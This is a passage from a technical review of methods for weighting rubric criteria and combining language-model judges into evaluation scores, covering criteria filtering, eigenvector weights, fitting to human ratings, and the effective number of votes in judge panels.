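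In one of the paper's own examples, a user asks for the shortest possible sales email about making websites faster. The initial list has seven criteria, including a limit of 100 words and a warning against irrelevant implementation details. The final list has 30 and rewards case studies, statistics, a metaphor, an outline of the process, and details of technologies such as caching. Only one criterion clearly asks for concise language. A long email would meet more of the criteria than the short one the user wanted, so with equal weights the rubric probably rewards length. If the strong model writes fuller emails than the weak one, the filter will keep the criteria that favor longer emails. The redundancy filter also left in two criteria about search-engine rankings.

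In JudgeBench, GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, so a criterion that separates GPT-4o from a weak model may not separate a correct answer from an incorrect one. Shen and colleagues don't report RRD's accuracy without the filter, so we don't know how much the filter contributed.

### Weights from pairwise comparisons

RRD changes both the criteria and the weights, so their effects are hard to separate. Yang and colleagues isolate the effect of the weights by giving every method the same criteria and the same yes-or-no verdicts, with half credit for ties. Their method, Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting (ICW), derives the weights from comparisons between criteria.

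For every pair of criteria, a language model is given the question and the full list and picks which of the two should count more. ICW runs each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, and accepts a preference only if both replies agree. It then records a fixed ratio in a matrix A. For example, an entry aᵢⱼ of 3 means that criterion i should count three times as much as criterion j. If there is no consistent preference, the entry is 1.

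The weights are the matrix's principal eigenvector, the vector w that satisfies Aw = λw for the largest possible λ. If the comparisons are consistent, the ratios between the weights match the matrix exactly. Otherwise, the weights are a compromise. λ equals the number of criteria when the comparisons are consistent and rises as they conflict, so ICW uses it to decide whether the model should reconsider.

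Yang and colleagues illustrate the benefit of unequal weights with a question about the capital of France. One answer correctly names Paris, and the other is wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing. With one criterion for each of these three features, equal weights favour the wrong answer by two criteria to one. If correctness counts three times as much as each of the others, the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the correct answer wins by 0.6 to 0.4.

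The next table gives the percentage of correct choices on six sets of answer pairs. Experts wrote the criteria for RubricBench, and the ResearchQA criteria came from survey articles. A trained language model wrote the rest.

| Answer pairs | Equal weights | RRD's whitened weights | ICW weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench (deliberately misleading pairs) | 77.1 | 78.0 | 79.5 |
| ResearchQA (scholarly questions) | 58.3 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
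| JudgeBench | 76.2 | 77.2 | 78.3 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0 | 76.0 | 76.9 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5 | 81.5 | 81.8 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0 | 74.4 | 76.2 |

Whitening gained 1.7 points on average, and ICW gained 2.6. The headline improvement of 5.79 per cent is a relative one, from 72.0 to 76.2. ICW's lead over whitening is under 2 points everywhere, and some of it could come from the team choosing two of ICW's settings separately for each benchmark. However, ICW beat whitening on average across four of the benchmarks at every ratio the team tested from 2 upwards.

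On JudgeBench, whitening gained only 1.0 point here, compared with 3.3 and 3.7 in Shen's experiment. The two experiments used different criteria and judges, but we would expect a smaller gain here if some of Shen's improvement came from breaking ties.

ICW can't detect inverted criteria either. It instructs the model to judge importance from the question and the list of criteria alone, ignoring possible answers and human preferences. All the weights are positive. If a criterion sounds essential but favours worse answers in practice, ICW will give it more weight and make the score worse.

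On some tasks, the choice of verifier, the model that checks the criteria, mattered far more than the weights. Good weights help little if the verifier can't tell whether an answer meets a criterion. With equal weights on JudgeBench, accuracy ranged from 58.9 per cent with GPT-4.1-mini to 80.2 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. ICW raised those figures to 60.7 and 83.0.

A stronger judge may also need explicit criteria less. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (He, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) had already used eigenvector weights on 620 JudgeBench pairs. With the weakest judge, gpt-oss-20b, a version of this method that allows for uncertain comparisons raised accuracy from 69.8 to 75.4 per cent. The strongest judge, Qwen3.5-35B, reached 87.4 per cent by scoring answers directly from 1 to 10, and no structured method improved on that.

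### Better criteria or better weights?

Shen's results allow a rough comparison. The table shows how many points each change added to the version before it.

| Change | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama, JudgeBench | Llama, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the writer sample answers | 23.9 | 9.5 | 14.5 | 9.2 |
| Decompose and filter the criteria | 3.2 | 6.5 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| Whiten the weights | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.7 |

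Showing the writer sample answers made the largest difference. After that, further work on the criteria added 2 to 7 points, and better weights added 2 to 4. Changes in the number of ties may have affected every row.

RRD's results also depended on which models wrote the samples. When all the samples came from GPT-4o, RRD with equal weights reached only 57.4 per cent on JudgeBench, barely more than GPT-4o's 55.6 without a rubric. Whitened weights raised this to 62.3. Reaching the full 73.3 required adding samples from Gemini 2.5 Pro, probably because Gemini solved problems that GPT-4o couldn't and its solutions shaped the criteria. If so, much of RRD's 17.7-point gain came from Gemini's solutions, which the judge without a rubric wasn't given. A fairer baseline would give that judge the same sample answers.

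### Pruning in Rubricon

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) turns RRD's misalignment filter into a number and reports results before and after pruning. The number, called the *strong–weak edge*, is the share of a strong model's answers that pass a criterion minus the share of a weak model's answers that do. The strong model, GPT-5.1, supplies five answers, and the weak one, Llama 3.1 8B, three.

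Rubricon writes five draft rubrics and keeps the one with the highest average edge. It then adds criteria drawn from the other drafts, from requirements in the question that the rubric missed, and from faults in answers written to test the rubric. Next, it prunes any criterion with an edge below −0.10 and any that a language model flags as one an evasive or weak answer could satisfy. It repeats the adding and pruning once.

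To test the rubrics, the team used them to score eight new answers per task and compared the resulting ranking with the one from an expert-written rubric. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between the two rankings over four benchmarks that cover finance, consulting, physics, law, health and consumer advice.

| Rubric | Criteria per task | Correlation with expert rubric |
|---|---|---|
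| Best draft | 20.6 | 0.364 |
| After adding, round 1 | 31.0 | 0.395 |
| After pruning, round 1 | 26.7 | 0.408 |
| After adding, round 2 | 35.6 | 0.400 |
| After pruning, round 2 | 32.3 | 0.428 |
| All five drafts pooled | 103.2 | 0.402 |

In the second round, adding nine criteria per task slightly lowered the correlation, and removing three raised it above its earlier level. Pruning improved the correlation in seven of the eight combinations of benchmark and round. The exception was consumer advice in the first round, where it fell from 0.376 to 0.354. Many of these changes are small compared with their standard errors, but the pattern is fairly consistent.

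Pooling all five drafts without any pruning also beat the best single draft. This fits the error bound, since adding many overlapping criteria can still help if most have positive edges. But the pooled rubric did worse than the final one, which had a third as many criteria.

The team doesn't separate the two pruning rules, so these results don't show how much of the improvement came from removing inverted criteria. In one example, about a friend with a swollen throat after eating peanuts, adding four criteria lowered the correlation from 0.613 to 0.420, and pruning raised it to 0.925. Several of the removed criteria were prohibitions that an evasive answer could easily satisfy, such as not saying that the emergency would resolve at home. If every answer passes such a criterion, removing it can't change the ranking, so removal can help only if the verifier was failing some answers, perhaps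 by mistake.

The edge estimates are also rough because they rest on few answers. If all three weak answers pass a criterion and one of the five strong answers fails it, the edge is −0.2 and Rubricon removes the criterion. Like RRD's filter, the estimate assumes that the stronger model's answers are better. Tkachenko and colleagues advise choosing two models that are far apart in ability, which makes it less likely that the weaker model gives the better answer. They also advise having experts review the final rubric. The same comparison could screen the criteria of a finished benchmark.

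### Criteria written by people

*RubricBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides expert-written criteria to compare with machine-written ones. The benchmark has 1,147 pairs of answers, chosen so that superficial features such as length and formatting make the worse answer look better. Experts wrote the yes-or-no criteria from the instruction alone.

With these criteria and equal weights, the judge in Yang's experiment chose correctly 77.1 per cent of the time. Tkachenko and colleagues tested six methods of writing criteria by machine on the same pairs, and accuracy ranged from 52.4 to 59.8 per cent. Rubricon was the most accurate and RRD reached 58.7 per cent, but the difference between them is smaller than their standard errors of nearly 2 points.

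The machine-written rubrics did worse even though their test was more lenient. Tkachenko and colleagues counted only comparisons in which the scores differed by more than 0.10, about half of them in Rubricon's case. If the discarded comparisons were decided at random, accuracy over all pairs would be about 55 per cent for both Rubricon and RRD.

The two studies used different verifiers, and the Rubricon study's verifier wasn't given the question. This could explain part of the gap of 17 points or more, but probably not most of it, because accuracy with the expert criteria stayed between 76.0 and 79.5 per cent across the five verifiers in Yang's study. A direct test would apply both kinds of criteria with the same verifier and tie rule.

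The experts did well when they saw only the question, whereas the language models in Shen's experiment failed under that condition. So a writer doesn't need sample answers to produce useful criteria. Samples may help a model mainly by supplying knowledge of the subject, or of likely mistakes, that an expert already has.

### The case for keeping overlapping criteria

RRD removes or down-weights overlapping criteria so that the score doesn't count the same thing repeatedly. Fu and colleagues argue for keeping them. They have a language model write criteria as a user, an expert in the subject, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist. In each role, the model writes three to seven criteria and weights them from 1 to 3. Fu and colleagues reason that if the same requirement comes up independently in several roles, it is probably important and should count more, so they remove a criterion only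 if its wording exactly matches another's.

They tested this choice by having a language model merge overlapping criteria and remove conflicting ones.

| Model | JudgeBench, kept | JudgeBench, merged | RewardBench 2, kept | RewardBench 2, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.1 | 47.1 | 51.2 | 46.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9 | 43.7 | 59.2 | 52.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 65.1 | 57.1 | 65.3 | 59.2 |

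Merging lowered accuracy by 5 to 13 points with these models, and by more than 12 points on both benchmarks with the GPT-OSS models, which have 20 and 120 billion parameters. However, merging also shortened the rubrics, which would have produced more ties, and removed conflicting criteria. The models doing the merging may have discarded useful criteria by mistake. The experiment is therefore good evidence against letting a language model rewrite the list, but weaker evidence that repeated criteria are more important.

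Repeating a criterion has the same effect as raising its weight, so it helps only if the repeated quality should count for more. Agreement between roles is weak evidence that it should, because the same language model plays all five and may repeat its own bias. In Yang's example about longer opening hours, overlap between criteria made the poorer answer win.

Lowering the weights of overlapping criteria seems safer than deleting them. In Yang's comparison, whitening kept every criterion and improved accuracy on all six sets of pairs. Tkachenko and colleagues tried deletion, using language models to flag duplicates. Removing every criterion that any check flagged also removed distinct requirements, while removing only those that all the checks flagged left duplicates behind. Neither approach consistently improved the rubrics.

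## Fitting many dimensions to human ratings

Whitening and importance comparisons both set weights without human ratings, so neither can detect a criterion that favours worse answers. Fitting weights to ratings can reveal one, because a dimension whose scores fall as the ratings rise gets a negative weight. Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025) gave an early demonstration of fitting to ratings in *LLM-RUBRIC*, first presented in 2024. When they prompted a language model to rate directly how satisfied a user would be with a conversation, its ratings were less accurate than guessing the same rating every time. A small network trained on people's ratings to combine the model's answers to nine questions did much better.

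The conversations were about Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. For training, five versions of an assistant produced 250 conversations with simulated users. Three raters from a pool of 24 professionals judged each conversation, which gave 741 usable sets of ratings. For testing, 13 of the same raters held 223 real conversations with three of those versions, and each rated their own conversations.

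The nine questions covered naturalness, the usefulness of the sources, three aspects of citation, redundancy, conciseness, the number of turns, and overall satisfaction, rated from 1 to 4. The language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, answered the same questions as the raters. The researchers asked it each question separately so that one answer wouldn't influence another.

### The calibration network

For each question, the researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to every possible answer. The network takes all these probabilities, x, and predicts how a particular rater, a, would answer question i. Leaving out the constant terms, it calculates

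z₁ = σ((W₁ + W₁ᵃ)x)

z₂ = σ((W₂ + W₂ᵃ)z₁)

pᵢ = softmax((Vᵢ + Vᵢᵃ)z₂)

The matrices W₁, W₂ and Vᵢ contain weights that all raters share, and those marked a contain adjustments for one rater. The function σ transforms each weighted sum nonlinearly, so the effect of one input can depend on the others. Softmax turns the final sums into probabilities that add to 1. The predicted rating is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by these probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2 for ratings 1 to 4 give a predicted rating of 2.8.

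The adjustments matter because a strict rater and a generous one may give the same conversation a 2 and a 4, and one rater may care more about citations than another. The network first learns to predict the answers to all nine questions, then trains on overall satisfaction alone.

### What the extra questions added

The table shows results on the real conversations. The error is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and actual ratings.

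| Prediction of overall satisfaction | Error | Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| The same guess every time | 0.82 | |
| Model's most likely rating | 1.19 | 0.11 |
| Model's average rating | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Network using the overall question only | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Network using all nine questions | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| The same, plus the rater's own answers to the other eight | 0.29 | 0.72 |

Calibrating the overall question alone barely improved on a constant guess. Adding the other eight questions raised the correlation from 0.21 to 0.35 and, according to the published figures, roughly halved the error. The last row suggests that the questions cover much of what satisfies people, and that the main weakness was GPT-3.5's answers. On redundancy, conciseness and the number of turns, its answers had a correlation of 0.06 or less with the raters' answers.

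However, the errors and correlations are hard to reconcile. If ratings have a standard deviation of s and predictions correlate with them at r, the error is at least s√(1 − r²). The real ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.8, so a correlation of 0.35 implies an error of at least 0.75, not 0.42. Averaging the correlations rater by rater could explain the difference if raters varied greatly in strictness, but the network with only the overall question could also adjust for strictness, and its error was still 0.78. It is safer to rely on the correlations, which show a real gain from the extra questions but also show that most of the variation in satisfaction remains unexplained.

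The researchers also removed one part at a time and refitted the network.

| Part removed | Pearson on real conversations |
|---|---|
| None | 0.350 |
| Redundancy | 0.348 |
| Naturalness | 0.313 |
| Whether citations support the claims | 0.311 |
| Overall satisfaction | 0.287 |
| Usefulness of the sources | 0.279 |
| Conciseness | 0.254 |
| Whether the assistant cited the best sources | 0.192 |
| Number of turns | 0.161 |
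| Whether claims have citations | 0.075 |
| Adjustments for individual raters | 0.198 |

Nine questions without the adjustments for individual raters did no better than one question with those adjustments. Redundancy was the only question whose removal made no real difference. But the drop to 0.075 when another question was removed is suspicious, because that network still had the overall question, which reached 0.21 alone. Adding seven inputs should not make a stable fit so much worse, so these figures are a poor guide to how much each question contributes.

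In the artificial conversations, the network could also predict satisfaction partly by recognizing one of the assistants. That assistant had no documents to cite, and the network received zeros for its four questions about sources and citations. Raters gave it 2.3 on average and the others about 3.0, so a score that only checked for the zeros would have correlated at about 0.3 with satisfaction, not far below the full network's 0.40. The priors in the Proof of Quality composite worked in a similar way. In the real conversations, the rating gap was only 0.13 points and the same check would have correlated at about 0.08, so the network's correlation of 0.35 there is better evidence that it used the content of the conversations.

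### Inverted and badly scaled dimensions

In the sky example, the relevance scores run backwards, so fitting gives them a negative weight, whereas a fixed positive weight would always push the worst answer up. The straight line that best predicts the human ratings from these scores is 10.5 − 9.6 × relevance. It gives answers A, B and C ratings of 8.6, 6.6 and 2.8, close to the human ratings of 9, 6 and 3.

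The Azure question about the number of turns is badly scaled. Answer 1 means that fewer turns would have been better, 2 that more were needed, and 3 that the number was right. A weighted sum of these codes would treat a conversation that was too short as better than one that was too long. The network receives a separate probability for each answer, so the order of the codes does not affect it.

A network can also learn that a dimension is inverted on one kind of text and correct on another, as long as its inputs distinguish the two kinds. A regression with one weight per dimension can't learn this without separate weights for each kind of text.

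This flexibility requires many labels. Even with the smallest layers that Hashemi and colleagues tried, each rater's adjustments contain several hundred parameters, while the average rater judged 31 conversations. The researchers stopped training early to limit overfitting. The network did reasonably well with a fifth of the training data, about 150 sets of ratings, and had almost stopped improving at four-fifths. Each set contains up to nine answers, so the full training data contains about 6,000 human answers.

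The individual adjustments also work only for people who have already supplied ratings, as all 13 test raters had. For a new text, Hashemi and colleagues suggest averaging the predictions for a trusted group of raters, which requires someone to decide whose preferences count. They didn't test the network on another subject.

### Support conversations: five scores, little new information

Even good dimensions add little if they overlap heavily. Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, had GPT-4.1 read 8,880 customer support conversations at a consumer-goods company. The model estimated how much effort the customer had to make and how satisfied they were overall, with the agent, with the outcome and with the product. The table covers 284 conversations that had all five scores and a rating from the customer.

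| Score | Spearman with the customer's rating |
|---|---|
| Overall | 0.67 |
| Agent | 0.66 |
| Outcome | 0.65 |
| Product | 0.56 |
| Effort | −0.56 |
| Sum of all five, with effort reversed | 0.65 |
| The same sum without product | 0.66 |

Both composites came within 0.02 of the overall score, but neither beat it. Across 3,310 conversations, the overall score correlated at 0.94 with outcome, 0.85 with agent and −0.84 with effort. To help, a new dimension must correlate with the target at more than rc, which for reversed effort was 0.67 × 0.84 = 0.56. Its correlation was 0.56, so it could add almost nothing.

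The agent score passes its threshold of 0.57 more easily. The formula for optimal weights suggests that a combination of overall and agent could reach about 0.69. Hong and Potteiger tested simple sums and didn't fit weights to the customers' ratings, so their study doesn't rule out a gain of that size. Confirming such a gain would take many more than 284 ratings.

Some of the overlap may arise because GPT-4.1 produced all five scores in one response, which could encourage a halo effect. Hashemi and colleagues asked each question separately. The scores may also overlap because conversations that go well do so in every respect. Hong and Potteiger acknowledge that their design can't separate the two explanations.

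The designers defined an effort score of 5 as the most effort, so they expected the score to fall as satisfaction rose and could reverse it without fitting anything. The correlation was −0.54 across all 406 rated conversations with an effort score. If they had forgotten to reverse it, an equal mix of overall satisfaction and effort would have correlated at only about 0.19 with the customers' ratings.

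They also checked the direction against a separate survey. The effort score correlated at −0.26 with customers' ratings of how easy the interaction was and at −0.40 with their ratings of its speed.

Hong and Potteiger then read the 83 conversations in which the model's overall score and the customer's rating differed by at least two points. In 23 of them, the model gave a high score to a polite, fluent conversation that never completed the customer's task. None of the five dimensions measured task completion, so adding a score for it might help more than adding another that overlaps with overall satisfaction, though they haven't tested this. Hong and Potteiger work for Dimension Labs, whose platform produced the scores, so they had little commercial reason to report that four of the five didn't improve prediction.

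### Combining existing metrics

Collecting answers to nine questions from 24 people is expensive. Fitting a combination of existing metrics to one overall human rating is cheaper. In *MetaMetrics*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2024) tried two ways of doing this. One searches for the weights that give the highest agreement with human ratings, and the other fits decision trees, which can combine metrics in more complicated ways. Before fitting, the researchers reversed any metric for which higher scores are known to mean worse quality.

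The table shows the tree version's results on four sets of questions, measured by Kendall correlation. When there are no ties, this is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

| Question set | Ratings for fitting | Best single metric | Equal weights | Fitted, all metrics | Fitted, five metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 4,528 | 0.517 | 0.425 | 0.543 | 0.540 |
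| TriviaQA | 2,906 | 0.435 | 0.405 | 0.471 | 0.488 |
| NarrativeQA | 150 | 0.584 | 0.564 | 0.601 | 0.626 |
| SemEval | 90 | 0.518 | 0.487 | 0.486 | 0.503 |

Equal weights did worse than the best single metric on all four sets. Weights fitted to human ratings did better than the best single metric on three of them, but on the smallest set the word-overlap metric ROUGE-L stayed ahead. Cutting the combination to five metrics helped on the three smaller sets and made almost no difference on the largest, as we would expect if small samples have too little data to estimate many weights reliably.

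The gains were smaller when a strong metric was already available. On summaries, a GPT-4 judge called G-Eval had an average Kendall correlation of 0.422 with human ratings. The best combination fitted to 510 ratings reached 0.447 and used only two metrics. On translations, even with 150,343 ratings for fitting, the fitted trees averaged 0.825, the same as the best single metric, and equal weights averaged 0.824.

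### Fitting with fewer than 100 labels

*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for developers with fewer than 100 human ratings. A language model writes new metrics for the task, and a search selects 30 candidates from these and a bank of 48 existing metrics. The method then weights the candidates, keeps the five with the largest weights and refits them.

The fitting method, partial least squares, gives each standardised metric a weight proportional to its own correlation with the human ratings. It ignores overlap between metrics, which the optimal weights account for, so it doesn't have to estimate how every pair correlates. Its weights are ideal for independent metrics but too high for overlapping ones. In the earlier worked cases, it would give the independent dimension its best weight of 0.4. It would also give 0.4 to the overlapping thoroughness score, lowering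 the composite's agreement with the target from 0.75 to 0.68.

Finally, the method removes any newly written metric with a negative weight. The language model wrote these metrics to rise with quality, so a negative weight is a sign of a faulty metric or a chance result. With so few ratings, removing the metric is safer than using it in reverse. Existing metrics can keep negative weights because a measure such as length may count against an answer.

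The next table compares the method with the best existing metric, a single overall judge, and a version of the decision trees from Winata and colleagues. The figures are Kendall correlations, and Qwen3 32B is the language model throughout.

| Task | Best existing metric | Single judge | AutoMetrics | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence simplification | 0.246 | 0.294 | 0.316 | 0.127 |
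| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.327 | 0.334 | 0.342 | 0.204 |
| Product descriptions (57 labels) | 0.193 | 0.272 | 0.382 | −0.214 |
| Code edits | 0.138 | 0.025 | 0.145 | 0.025 |
| Travel plans (37 labels) | 0.074 | 0.276 | 0.365 | −0.119 |

AutoMetrics came first on every task, though only narrowly on helpfulness and code edits. Its result for travel plans is fragile. With GPT-4o-mini instead of Qwen3, its correlation on that task was −0.034, while the single judge's was 0.199. The test set also had at most 35 plans.

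The decision trees did worse than the best existing metric on every task, and on the two smallest datasets their scores correlated negatively with human ratings. At most 43 product descriptions were available for testing, so chance alone could move a correlation by about 0.1 in either direction, and the true correlation may be closer to zero. Either way, fitting a flexible model to 57 labels didn't produce a useful score.

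Ryan and colleagues separately tested how many metrics to keep, using development data. Five did better than one on three tasks, most clearly on product descriptions, where the correlation rose from 0.353 to 0.474. On helpfulness and travel plans, the best single metric did slightly better than five. The benefit of more labels levelled off at about 80. With fewer labels than that, the method uses only newly written metrics by default, because weak existing metrics can correlate by chance with a small set of ratings.

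Other work suggests a similar minimum. *VegaChat* (2026), which scores computer-generated charts, reports a correlation of 0.71 between its hand-weighted composite and human ratings of 171 charts. Fitting the weights raised the correlation to 0.73, which was 0.06 higher than with equal weights and matched a rival judge that gives a single score.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) fitted only a slope and an intercept for each rubric, but even this fit reduced agreement with people when there were fewer than about 40 to 80 rated items. *HypoEval* (2025) used at most 30 rated texts to choose five dimensions by their correlation with human scores. With 30 texts, a dimension unrelated to quality will show a correlation stronger than 0.18, positive or negative, by chance about a third of the time.

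### Using fitted weights on new tasks

Weights fitted to one set of ratings may not suit another. *JudgeProfile* fitted a separate set of 87 weights to each of 17 datasets, which raised average agreement with the reference labels from 66.5 to 72.0 per cent and improved all 21 language-model judges. Some of those labels came from AI systems or benchmark answers instead of people. In a smaller test with four judges, fitting to 32 labels per dataset made two judges slightly worse, while fitting to 256 improved all four by 1.7 to 4.1 points.

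The datasets needed separate weights because the preferred answers tended to be wordier in one and less wordy in another, so a verbosity weight learned on the first would have the wrong sign on the second. Weights can transfer when the tasks are more alike. Winata and colleagues fitted a combination of metrics on one set of image captions, and it still beat every individual metric on another set, although fitting on that second set worked better. Changing the language model can also worsen the fit, as Ryan and colleagues found when they used one model to apply metrics built with another.

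A fitted composite also inherits the faults of its training ratings. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) combined ten language-model judges, each with its own rubric, by fitting them to ratings from simulated people. The combination was robust to changes in individual judges but vulnerable to systematic errors in the training ratings. It also gave very little importance to harmlessness. If few of the training answers are harmful, a harmlessness score will hardly help predict their ratings, and the fitted composite may miss a harmful answer.

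## Panels of judges compared with human raters

A panel of judges also produces a composite score. It combines evaluators instead of aspects of quality, but judges, like dimensions, can duplicate one another, add noise or favour worse answers. The simplest panel takes a majority vote. Suppose five judges compare two answers, one better than the other, and each judge picks the better one 65 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the panel will be right in 76.5 per cent of comparisons.

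If one of the five judges is inverted and picks the better answer only 35 per cent of the time, the panel's accuracy falls to 67.2 per cent, barely above the 65 per cent of a single good judge. Dropping the inverted judge and settling ties with a coin toss raises accuracy to 71.8 per cent. Reversing its votes instead restores the full 76.5 per cent, because the reversed votes are right 65 per cent of the time.

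The fifth vote matters only when the other four are tied. An extra judge therefore helps this panel if it is right more than half the time, and a judge that guesses makes no difference. With two inverted judges, accuracy drops to 56.0 per cent.

Real judges often make the same mistakes. Suppose that all the good judges share a single verdict on 40 per cent of comparisons and judge independently on the rest. The shared verdict is right 65 per cent of the time, so each good judge is as accurate as before, but the errors of any two now correlate at 0.4.

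| Panel | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| One good judge | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| Five good judges | 76.5% | 71.9% |
| Four good judges and one inverted | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| The inverted judge dropped | 71.8% | 69.1% |
| The inverted judge's votes reversed | 76.5% | 71.9% |

Shared errors reduce the benefit of having a panel. They also reduce the damage from the inverted judge, which can't change the result when the other four agree. Adding judges of the same kind would help only a little. A panel with this much shared error could never be right more than 86 per cent of the time, whereas a very large panel of independent judges would almost always be right.

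### How many votes a panel is worth

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured shared errors in a panel of nine models from seven developers. Three of the four tests used short reasoning questions from the datasets MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI. Each question had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. The fourth test used pairs of answers from RewardBench.

If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. This is the quantity under the square root in the earlier formula for equal weights. On MNLI, φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above about 2.6.

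| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Majority of nine | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Prediction for independent errors | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The best single judge clearly beat the panel on three tests and tied with it on MNLI. However, finding the best judge requires human labels, and the best judge on MNLI was a different model from the best on SNLI. Picking one of the nine judges at random would have averaged 67.5 per cent on MNLI, so the panel was still a reasonable choice for a developer without labels.

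Doubtful human labels can't explain most of the overlap in the judges' errors, because the panel was worth only 2.67 votes even on the MNLI questions where at least 80 per cent of people agreed. Faulty labels could still exaggerate the overlap, since every judge that answers correctly is marked wrong when the majority label is wrong.

Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it seems. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI questions and were wrong on 9 per cent of those. Using models from different developers hardly helped, since errors correlated at about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different developers. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2 per cent.

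Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were worth only 1.97 to 2.23 votes on the same three reasoning datasets. They also searched for better panels of five and seven judges. Swapping at most two members of a panel made up of the most accurate models made its errors more varied and raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The models removed ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and their replacements between 15th and 32nd. The gains are small and finding them requires human labels, but overlap matters as well as accuracy, as it does when adding a scoring dimension.

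Sometimes removing a judge is enough to make a panel more accurate. In Kohli's panel, Gemini 2.5 Pro was about as accurate as the average member, but its errors correlated at 0.60 with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dropping Gemini raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI by 1.3 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.1 to 2.6.

### A vote of three on research plans

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) compared a panel of judges with human experts on a more open-ended task. For each of 100 research goals in machine learning, three experts compared two plans that a language model wrote, one before extra training and one after. Three language-model judges compared plans in the same way. The table shows how often they agreed with the majority of the experts.

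| Judge | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 75.3 ± 9.4% | 0.44 ± 0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9 ± 9.2% | 0.27 ± 0.23 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 50.0 ± 10.6% | 0.08 ± 0.16 |
| Majority of the three | 69.2 ± 9.4% | 0.30 ± 0.20 |

The vote did worse than the best judge, but the gap of 6 points amounts to about six research goals, and the intervals overlap heavily. The vote could have fallen short even if the judges shared no errors. When one of three judges is right only half the time and all errors are independent, the majority is exactly as accurate as the average of the other two. Here that would be 74.6 per cent, slightly below GPT-5-Thinking's figure.

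Kappa is (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each side picks each option. Correcting for chance matters here because the experts preferred the trained model's plan about 70 per cent of the time. A judge that always chose that plan would agree with them about as often as the vote of three judges did, but its kappa would be 0. Gemini's kappa is well below GPT-5-Thinking's, despite similar agreement, because Gemini chose the trained model's plans more often.

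Claude's kappa with the experts was negative on two of the five criteria that both judged. It was −0.085 for which plan better met the requirements, even though they agreed 78 per cent of the time. To see how, suppose that the experts and the judge each choose the trained model's plan for 89 of 100 goals, but never both choose the other plan for the same goal. They agree on 78 goals. They would agree on 80 per cent by chance, so kappa is −0.12.

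Reversing a judge's votes because its kappa is negative can reduce agreement, in this example from 78 per cent to 22. Claude's kappas are also close enough to zero to be well within the margin of error for so few goals, so the safest reading is that its verdicts on those criteria carried little information. Goel and colleagues suggest systematic disagreement, but establishing that would take more data.

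The three judges were all strict when they checked rubric criteria, while the experts were lenient. For the trained model's plans, the judges' majority vote agreed with the experts on 97 per cent of the criteria that the experts marked as unmet, but on only 35 per cent of those they marked as met. Voting did not remove this difference because all three judges were strict. Removing it would require calibrating the judges' scores against human ratings.

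### Medians and trimmed means

Taking the median of numerical scores protected the Proof of Quality panel from its one inverted judge. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest scores before averaging, works similarly. If four good judges give a good answer 7, 7, 8 and 8 and an inverted judge gives it 1, the mean is 6.2, the median is 7 and the trimmed mean is 7.3.

A bad judge still has some influence on the median. A majority vote is the median of yes-or-no verdicts, and in the first example a single inverted judge lowered its accuracy by 9 points.

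The median and the trimmed mean both fail when most of the judges invert their scores, which could happen if a developer gave them all the same misleading instructions. Suppose two good judges give a good answer 8 and a poor one 2, while three inverted judges give the good answer 2 and the poor one 8. The median is 2 for the good answer and 8 for the poor one. The trimmed means are 4 and 6, so both methods rank the answers backwards.

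### Estimating each judge's errors

A judge that is reliably wrong is as informative as one that is reliably right. In 1979, the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that can use this information. It estimates a table of error rates for each judge, giving the probability of each verdict for each possible true answer.

In the vote example, a vote from a good judge multiplies the odds of the answer it chose by 0.65/0.35, or 1.86. A vote from the inverted judge multiplies those odds by 0.35/0.65, or 0.54, so it counts as evidence for the other answer. When the four good judges are tied, the method picks the answer that the inverted judge voted against. Weighting the votes this way has the same effect as reversing the inverted judge's votes, and it restores accuracy to 76.5 per cent.

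The method can estimate the error tables without any known true answers. It usually starts with the majority verdicts as provisional answers and counts how often each judge disagrees with them. It uses these counts to recalculate the probability of each answer, then updates the counts, repeating both steps until the estimates settle.

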